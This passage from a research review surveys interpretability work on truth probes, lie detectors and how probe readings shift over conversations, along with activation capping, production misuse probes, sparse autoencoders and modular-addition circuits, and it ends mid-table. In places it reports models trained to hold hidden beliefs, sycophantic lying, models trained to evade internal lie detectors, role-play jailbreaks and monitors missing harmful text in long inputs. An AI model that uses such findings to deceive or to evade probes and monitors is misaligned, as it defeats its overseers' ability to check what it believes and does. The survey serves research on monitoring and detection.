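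The number y also has a constant meaning. The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not", so y indicates whether Paris belongs with the country named. It looks unreliable only to an analyst who expects it to represent the truth of the whole sentence, much as the Othello directions did to analysts who expected them to represent black and white.

In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. The AUC for t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always scored false negated statements higher than true ones. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. They built a classifier from t_G and an adjustment for whether the statement is negated. It was 93.9% accurate on topics it hadn't seen,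 about the same as logistic regression (94.6%) and better than CCS (84.8%). It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations.

They then tested the classifier on lies that the model told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer. It was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The test used only 104 replies, which one of the researchers had judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful. The scenarios with an incentive to lie also had different prompts from those without one, so the replies differed in more than their honesty.

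After they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still tell true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore also has narrower directions that correlate with truth on only one subject, and a probe trained on one subject will pick up a mixture of the general and narrow directions.

### Transfer in more capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the negation failure to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, across six topics and eight Llama models. Probes on the two Llama 2 7B models failed on every topic. Probes succeeded on four topics for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for its post-trained version. In the stronger models, the choice among four types of probe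 made little difference.

The threshold for success was low, since any AUC above 0.5 counted, and the probes read only one layer of each model. But a control shows that the probes didn't create the direction themselves. For statements about animals, all four probes reached an AUC of 1.0 on the trained Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

Bao and colleagues then tested how well a probe trained on single statements generalised in Llama 3.1 8B. It generalised to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on three of the six topics. It also generalised to judging proposed answers to exam and trivia questions. Placing wrongly answered examples before an exam question made almost no difference, which suggests that the probe responds to the final answer rather than to the overall truthfulness of the prompt.

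The probe's practical benefit was modest. When the model answered trivia questions repeatedly, 55.3% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct.

### Transfer between tasks

Azizian and colleagues at Apple had models answer questions from seven datasets: three of general knowledge, one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. In Qwen2.5 7B, the main model they studied, probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly to biology and mathematics.

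The directions mostly differed too. The cosine similarity between two probes was below 0.5 for most pairs, though it exceeded 0.7 for two of the general-knowledge datasets. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 activation dimensions as possible. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their dimensions.

The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, whereas random directions in so large a space would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Sparse probes can also exaggerate differences, because they may keep any one of several dimensions that carry the same information.

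Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide for another reason. Suppose that activations vary a lot along x (variance 1) and hardly at all along y (variance 0.0001). Probes with coefficients (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But y is almost constant, so the two probes give almost the same scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, allow for this with the Mahalanobis cosine,

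cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the probes' coefficients and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. For the two probes above it is 0.995. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. Some of this success is built in, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is accurate there and the other gives nearly the same scores, the other must be accurate as well.

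Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model replaces its original answer with the one the user prefers. They did equally badly under a prompt to pretend to be dishonest, which makes a true statement the unexpected one. A probe trained under that prompt had an AUC of 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

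Yet a single probe trained on all these kinds of example did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist, and that failed transfer between two domains doesn't show that the general direction is missing. As further evidence, they erased the information that predicts one kind of truth and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still transferred to some kinds of truth but not others, as one would expect if different kinds share different subsets of directions.

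The success of the joint probe has a less interesting explanation, however. Suppose that n tasks have unrelated truth directions w₁, …, wₙ. Their sum gives an activation a from the first task the score

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)·a = w₁·a + (w₂ + … + wₙ)·a.

If the other directions carry no information about truth on this task, they only add noise to the sum. The sum can therefore work on every task even if the tasks have nothing in common. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, which fits this account. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh.

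Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples of the same kinds it was trained on, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie. They warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. A company could still use such a probe as a monitor, but only for the kinds of cases the company had collected.

### Statements that take several steps to check

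The studies above changed the subject or kind of statement, and often its difficulty too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their factual statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France", through negations and pairs, to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. All of these drew on the same knowledge of where cities are. Their arithmetic statements had one, two or three operations.

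In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the simplest city statements worked well on negations and pairs but poorly on counting. Training on a harder task, counting over two cities, didn't solve the problem. That probe had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was present but lay along a different direction. The drop came as soon as the list had three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting.

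Probes trained on one-step arithmetic problems likewise did worse on two-step problems and worse still on three-step ones, and a probe trained on two-step problems scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. This is weaker evidence that the direction changes, because under one of the prompts even a probe trained on three-step problems scored only 0.59 on new ones, so there may have been little to find. If a model can't check a sum before it starts writing, it has no result for a probe to read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and their harder statements were also longer. The same pattern appeared in a smaller Llama model and two Gemma models.

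### Why the studies disagree

The studies put different questions to different parts of the model.

| Study | Main model and layer | What the probe predicts | What changed between training and test | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, layer 12 | Truth of a given statement | Topic, negation, sentence structure, language | Good |
| Bao and colleagues | Eight Llama models, one layer each | Truth of a given statement or answer | Negation, sentence structure, question format | Better in stronger models |
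| Azizian and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, last layer | Correctness of the model's own answer | Dataset | Mostly poor |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33 | Truth of a statement or honesty of a reply | Kind of truth or lie | Good across truths, poor on some lies |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | Truth of a given statement | Number of steps, prompt | Poor once counting is needed |

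The choice of layer explains much of the disagreement over negation. Poulis and colleagues found that between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative city statements classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly but misclassified almost all negated ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P.

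The Paris example reproduces the reversal if y varies twice as much as x. The affirmative-only probe becomes x + 2y, which gives the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and the false statement "Paris is not in France" a score of 3. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing, and they describe the early signal as a surface feature. But that signal would look the same if the model first retrieved whether the city is in the country and applied the "not" a few layers later.

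This also suggests another explanation for Bao and colleagues' results on weaker models. They read Llama 2 7B at layer 12 or 13 of 32, and the model might represent negated statements consistently at a later layer. The choice of layer explains Azizian and colleagues' results less easily, because they got similar results three-quarters of the way through the model.

Their results probably depend more on what the probe had to predict. A model that reads "Paris is in Japan" can compare it with what it has learned about Paris. When a model gives a wrong answer, it often has no better answer stored, so a probe can only detect signs that the model is likely to be mistaken. Those signs may well differ between a biology question about an obscure protein and a long calculation. Poor transfer between such probes is therefore weak evidence about whether the model marks the statements it reads as true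 or false.

The prompt around a statement can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction became almost orthogonal to the one found without a prompt. Adding only the question left the direction largely unchanged. Replacing the question with meaningless words also shifted the direction, but by less. In other experiments, truth readings reversed within a single dialogue.

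A lie detector has to find cases where the model represents one thing and asserts another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On these models, activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also reports that developers can train a model to evade the paper's internal readout.

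### Four conditions for a belief

A truth direction that classifies statements accurately may not represent what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

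Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might track truth because this improves its predictions. They are replying to critics who reject the question because a model only predicts the next word. Their reply is that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people keep track of the truth in many areas because it helps them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein look for evidence inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering bets for money, but a language model can't collect the winnings and may have no preference for money.

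| Condition | What it asks | How far the evidence meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the reading match the facts where the model should know them? | Largely met for simple facts |
| Coherence | Do readings of logically related statements fit together? | Partly met, in capable models and at middle or later layers |
| Uniformity | Does the same reading work across domains? | Met across many topics, but not across tasks or kinds of lie |
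| Use | Does the model rely on it when producing text? | Some evidence for narrow directions, little for a general one |

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier shows why accuracy isn't enough, since it was accurate on the original statements but failed when "not" was added. CCS shows that coherence isn't enough either, because a probe can give perfectly complementary probabilities while tracking something other than truth. Most of the evidence for coherence is also indirect. A high AUC shows that true statements tend to score above false ones, but it doesn't show that a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1.

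The evidence on whether models use truth directions is mixed. Bao and colleagues, who ran no such tests themselves, report that Marks and Tegmark found strong effects on the model when they changed activations along their truth direction. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one. Steering along narrow directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

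These effects are small, and the comparison may be unfair to the general direction. All the questions were factual, while the general direction also came from examples of sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of narrow ones, and that the model uses the narrow ones. If so, the direction that best meets the condition of uniformity would fail the condition of use. It could still serve for monitoring, but not for logging the model's beliefs, because the log would record a quantity that plays no part in what the model writes.

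## How internal readings change during a conversation

Most of the truth experiments gave the model a statement by itself or with a short prompt. An assistant often answers after many earlier messages, which may have set up a game, an argument or a fictional character. A monitor built on isolated statements will work in these conversations only if the direction it reads keeps the same meaning throughout.

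Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They fitted probes to standalone questions and then applied them at successive points in a conversation. They mainly used the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

### Scoring both answers to a question

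The questions all had yes-or-no answers, with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. A language model wrote them and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, and the researchers removed any ambiguous ones. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences).

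The researchers tested a question at a given point in a conversation by adding it as the user's next message and writing "Yes" as the model's reply. They recorded the activations while the model processed that word, then did the same with "No". Because they supplied both answers, they could see how the model represents each one, including the one it wouldn't generate. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to predict which answers were factual, and kept the other 10% for testing.

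They summarised each test with a margin score,

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. Suppose that for the question about sound in space the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the probe now ranks the false answer above the true one. If both scores instead fall by 6, to −3 and −8, the contribution is still 5. The margin therefore ignores shifts that affect both answers equally, although such a shift could still push a monitor's score across a fixed threshold. In one of the conversations, all answers did drift towards "non-factual".

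### Opposite day

A prompt of three short exchanges reversed the first probe. In the first exchange, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply is that it is not opposite day, followed by a refusal. The other two exchanges are example questions with false answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After the announcement, the probe separated true and false answers much less clearly, and after the examples it scored the false ones higher. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way.

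Post-training encourages assistants to answer factually, so in ordinary prompts the factual answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. A probe fitted to those prompts can't separate whether an answer is factual from whether the model is supposed to give it.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on generic questions, both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually true. The new direction had to separate true answers from false ones in the same way even when the prompt called for false answers. They also chose a layer where the probe worked on held-out generic questions under every prompt, including the longer conversations they used next.

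### Readings that reverse on one topic

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In the first, a published conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian religious traditions) and ends up calling itself a god.

The refitted probe's margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions throughout, but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation. The choice of layer, which explained much of the disagreement over negation, matters little here because the reversal appeared at about the layer where factuality first became decodable and persisted through the later layers.

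Gemma's own answers changed too. The table shows how many were correct.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

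After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly but still got 95% of general facts right. The probe's reading changed along with the answers, which is a bad result for lie detection. In the opposite-day conversation, by contrast, the refitted direction still separated true from false answers to generic questions, even though Gemma answered most of them wrongly.

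The consciousness results are harder to interpret because the labels treat "No" as the factual answer to whether Gemma has conscious experiences, and philosophers dispute that answer. Lampinen and colleagues included the more extreme role-play about chakras because its correct answers should be less ambiguous. Contrast-consistent search was less robust still, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

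### What makes the readings move

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's readings switched back and forth depending on which side it was playing. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the model reviews and criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras questions then moved back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero. The margin on generic questions fell, which the researchers had not expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

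Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues had the user ask for a science-fiction story and put the story in the model's reply. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the readings, while one about a language model with the same name becoming conscious changed them more. This suggests that the readings change more when the model appears to have made a false claim itself than when the claim is only part of a story.

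Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion model showed little change. Size itself may be the cause, or the smallest model may use earlier messages less.

Qwen3 14B's internal readings also reversed on opposite day, for both factuality and ethics. But without any conversation, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, which is about chance. The researchers therefore had no reliable starting point for testing it on the longer conversations, so the central result comes only from the Gemma family.

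They also tested steering with a direction that predicts a "Yes" answer from the token before the answer. With no prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed answers towards "Yes". A developer who tests a steering method in one long conversation can't assume it will work in another.

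These steering tests don't show that Gemma uses the factuality direction, because they changed a different direction at a different token. The main probe reads activations after the answer is in place, so Lampinen and colleagues had no straightforward way to check whether its direction affects that answer. They acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they used few conversations and concepts, that the test question itself might change the readings, and that they don't know the mechanism behind the reversal.

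### Playing a role, changing a belief or reading something else

The conversation may have changed what Gemma believes. Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma represents claims from the standpoint of whatever role it is playing. It is also possible that the probe never measured truth.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in separating belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and hold across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes.

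Acceptance can also guide what a model writes, apply across many subjects and be fairly coherent. A representation could therefore meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief and still be a form of acceptance. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance, and that designing a dataset to separate them is an unsolved problem.

The two-sided argument provides some evidence about whether Gemma's readings reflect belief or acceptance. Its reading returned to the old position every time the speaker changed, which looks much more like acceptance. Arguments accumulate during a debate, so there would be little reason for the reading to return if Gemma were updating a belief in response to them. The readings for general facts were stable, as one would expect of beliefs, but the conversations gave Gemma little reason to accept anything different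 about those facts.

Stability alone can't settle whether a reading reflects belief, because some philosophers think human beliefs are fragmented, with different beliefs active in different contexts. A better test would vary the evidence and the role separately. For example, researchers could give the model new evidence for a claim without asking it to take a side, then ask it to argue for the claim without new evidence. If only the evidence changed the reading, that would support the view that the reading reflects belief. Lampinen and colleagues did not run this comparison.

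Friedman and Duede prefer to start from behaviour. They point to a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for a view and then gave them a related choice, such as whether to use disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. A developer can act on these shifts without knowing whether the models have beliefs. But behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as probe readings, since a model that answers every question about chakras wrongly may believe its answers or merely accept them. Lampinen and colleagues varied the context much as Friedman and Duede recommend, and they learned more by recording activations as well as answers.

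The third explanation may be compatible with role-play. The probe may measure what the current speaker believes rather than what is true. With no earlier conversation, the speaker is the ordinary assistant, whose beliefs are mostly true. On opposite day, the speaker knows the facts and deliberately says the reverse. In the chakras conversation, the speaker believes in chakras, and in the debate, each side believes its own case. An assistant that writes a story on request doesn't believe the story's claims. Labeling the reading as the speaker's belief would fit all these results, much as the labels "mine" and "theirs" made sense of the Othello directions.

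The label "what the character believes" still needs a test that it could fail, as the Othello labels do. A researcher could write a character who privately rejects chakras but praises them to sell chakra treatments. If the label is right, the probe should mark the sales talk as false. In that case, a monitor that uses the probe might catch a character who lies, but it would miss one who sincerely repeats a user's delusion. To catch the second character, the developer would need to know which character is speaking.

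### Measuring drift from the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model has moved from its usual character, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, the researchers combined five system prompts (instructions that come before the user's messages) with 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses that did. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activation when it behaves normally, which gave a direction they called the assistant axis.

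The models' activations give some support to this choice. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the role averages varied most was close to the assistant axis in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The roles also fell along that direction in nearly the same pattern in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or a life history.

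Lu and colleagues had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. The tested models stayed close to their default character when they helped with coding and writing. They drifted furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to break their safety training.

The latest user message mattered most. Its content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. A request for a checklist tended to move the model back towards the assistant end of the axis, while pressure to describe its inner experience moved it away. This fits how Gemma's readings switched from turn to turn in the debate. However, the latest message also reflects the earlier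 conversation, so history may still matter.

Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first response was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But a position on the axis shows only how far the model has drifted, not which character it has drifted towards. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

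To limit the drift, they tried "activation capping", which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is h's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at position 2 moves up to 5, and an activation at position 7 stays where it is. Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the default assistant's average and applied it at several layers in Qwen and Llama. This capping reduced harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. It also helped when they replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that Qwen was becoming conscious, and with capping it gave more cautious replies.

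These replays suggest that the axis can keep its meaning deep into a conversation, because moving activations along it still had the intended effect. The evidence is limited because the users were simulated and the tests left out reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight line captures everything about the assistant character.

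Neither study measured the assistant axis and the factuality readings together. If role-play explains the chakras reversal, Gemma should move away from the assistant end of the axis as its readings reverse, and capping should reduce the reversal. The debate would be a harder case because both speakers are language models, so they may be equally close to the default assistant even though they hold opposite views.

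### Long inputs to production probes

A probe can also fail on a long input without any change of role. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models in cyberattacks. Existing probe designs had trouble with inputs much longer than the training examples. New designs handled the longer inputs, but probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as multi-turn conversations and attackers who adapt to the monitor. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

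Long inputs can cause a monitor to miss harmful text because of how it combines scores from many tokens. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4 per token and everything else scores −1. In an input of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, which a threshold of 0 would catch. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.98 and the monitor misses the passage, although each token's score still means the same thing. A design that looks for the highest-scoring passage would still find it. That design would not help if the reading had reversed, because the harmful passage would no longer have the high scores. The success of new designs on long inputs suggests that the information was still in Gemini's activations and that the older probes combined it badly.

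Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy for the compute used by pairing probes with a prompted classifier, a language model that reads and judges the text. Such a classifier could also help when a conversation has changed what a probe's direction represents, since it doesn't depend on that direction.

### Why sparse autoencoders neglect earlier context

A related problem arises with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because people usually read a feature as if its label applied equally throughout a text. Lampinen and colleagues argue that their results undermine this assumption, although they tested probes, not SAE features. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how SAEs are trained.

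If xₜ is the activation at token t, D is the dictionary and zₜ lists how active each feature is, training minimises

Σₜ [‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)],

where the first term is the reconstruction error and R penalises the use of many features. In Bayesian terms, this is the same as looking for the most probable features under the prior

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ ∏ₜ exp(−λR(zₜ)).

Probabilities multiply like this only when events are independent. The SAE's prior therefore implies that the features at one token carry no information about the features at the next. It also implies that a token late in a document needs about as many features as one near the start.

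Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's activations grew with position in the text. Each token's activation was also strongly related to earlier ones, and the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of its variance.

Data can override a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) prior, and attention has already mixed earlier context into each activation, so an SAE can learn a feature that stays active for a whole paragraph. But Lubana and colleagues prove that when activations vary in more ways than the SAE's limit on active features allows, some almost identical activations must get different sets of features. Someone reading the feature list could then see a sudden change of concept when the model's state had hardly changed.

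Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs), splits each activation into two parts. It uses attention over earlier tokens to construct the part that can be predicted from context, then describes the rest with sparse features, as a standard SAE would. After training on Gemma 2 2B activations from a billion tokens, it reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard SAEs.

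The predictable part picked up structure that SAEs largely missed. In stories, it grouped tokens by event, whereas SAE features mostly grouped them by word. Lubana and colleagues also tested 50 sentences like "The old man the boat", which makes sense only once the reader takes "man" as a verb. They compared these with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The predictable part related the subject and the verb in much the same way in both versions, while SAE features were very sensitive to the change.

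Lubana and colleagues fitted all the tools to the base model, then applied them to chats with the post-trained model. The predictable part of the activations still separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through the conversation. SAE features followed a jagged path and separated the speakers less clearly.

The smoothness is weak evidence, because the method builds the predictable part as a weighted average of earlier tokens, and averages change slowly. The separation of speakers and events is better evidence, since averaging alone wouldn't put the boundaries in the right places. Lubana and colleagues also found a little causal evidence. They gave the model a long random walk over a small network of words, from which it learned which words were neighbours. When they replaced the predictable part with another word's, the model's next prediction changed as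 expected for four of the nine words. Edits based on the other feature types didn't work.

The method assumes that the leftover features are independent over time, and it worked less well in the later layers of a Llama model. Lubana and colleagues also did not test whether the method keeps a label such as "factual" constant through a role-play. It might help a researcher notice that the speaker or situation has changed and that an old label therefore needs checking.

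### Whether context rules out fixed meanings

*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can fully account for how it interprets language. The evidence comes from the CHSH test, which physicists devised to check whether measured quantities could have had definite values before anyone measured them.

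In the language version, separate copies of a model read a sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Each copy gets one of four personas, called A, A′, B and B′, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver. Another call to the model codes each interpretation as +1 or −1. If E is the average product of two personas' answers, the test computes

S = E(A, B) − E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′).

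If the answers were fixed in advance as a, a′, b and b′, S would be the average of a(b − b′) + a′(b + b′). Each answer is +1 or −1, so one bracket would always be 0 and the other 2 or −2, and S would have to lie between −2 and 2. Agostino and colleagues ran about 32,700 trials on 32 models and found values of S outside this range in 577 of 1,621 combinations of model, words and settings.

Chance could produce many of these violations, because the researchers ran only ten trials per configuration. If a model's true S were exactly 2, with four correlations equal in size and each estimated from ten independent trials, the estimate of S would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 and would exceed 2 about half the time. The standard deviations they report for individual models run from 0.22 to 0.64, and most results cluster near 2. They don't report a test of whether the violations exceed what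 chance would produce.

The design raises another doubt because the copies of the model share no state, so their answers should be statistically independent once they have the sentence. Independent answers also obey the limit of 2, even when they are random. A genuine violation would more likely come from how the researchers combined the answers than from how the models interpret words.

Even a reliable violation would not show that a model lacks definite internal states, because Agostino and colleagues tested only outputs. Each copy computes specific activations from its persona and the sentence, and a researcher could record them. These activations reflect the context because the persona is part of the input. The surgeon's activations at "bank" can differ from the bus driver's, and a probe might still read the intended meaning correctly from both.

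Such a violation could challenge a dictionary that gives each word or feature one meaning regardless of context. Lampinen and colleagues provide more direct evidence against such fixed labels, because they recorded the activations and, for chakras and general facts, had answers to check them against.

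## Small networks trained repeatedly on the same task

Gemma's readings changed during a conversation although its weights stayed the same. If a developer trains a second model from scratch on the same data, the weights will differ too, and a tool built for the first model may not work on the second, which may do the same task in a different way. Large models are too expensive to train many times and too complicated to analyse completely, so researchers have studied retraining in small networks, on tasks where they can work out the whole mechanism.

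### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the model eventually learned to add the rest almost perfectly.

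The network treats each number as an angle. With modulus P and frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/P. At frequency 1 the numbers go once round the circle in order, and at frequency 3 they go round three times. The network then adds a and b in four steps:

1. Its embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting list of numbers, turns a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies.
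2. The attention and MLP modules multiply these to get the angle of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these scores over all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

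If a = 5 and b = 4, their sum modulo 7 is 2. Suppose one training run produces a network that uses only frequency 1, and another produces one that uses only frequency 3.

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 5 | 257.1° | 51.4° |
| Angle of 4 | 205.7° | 257.1° |
| Cosine of the sum's angle | (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 | (0.62)(−0.22) − (0.78)(−0.97) = 0.62 |
| Angle of the sum | 102.9° | 308.6° |

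The two networks then score the seven possible answers as follows.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Both added | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2.00 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

Both networks answer 2, but their highest-scoring wrong answers differ. A network that used both frequencies would score the right answer 1.60 above the next-highest answer, instead of 0.38. This larger margin is why real networks use several frequencies.

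A linear probe trained to read cos(2πa/7) in the first network fails on the second, even after refitting. The second network contains only cos(6πa/7) and sin(6πa/7), which are uncorrelated with cos(2πa/7) over the seven possible numbers, so the best linear prediction is 0 for every number. The second network still distinguishes all seven numbers, because each has its own place on the circle, but their order around the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

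### Five runs with different seeds

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their random seed. All five used the algorithm above, with these frequencies out of a possible 56:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
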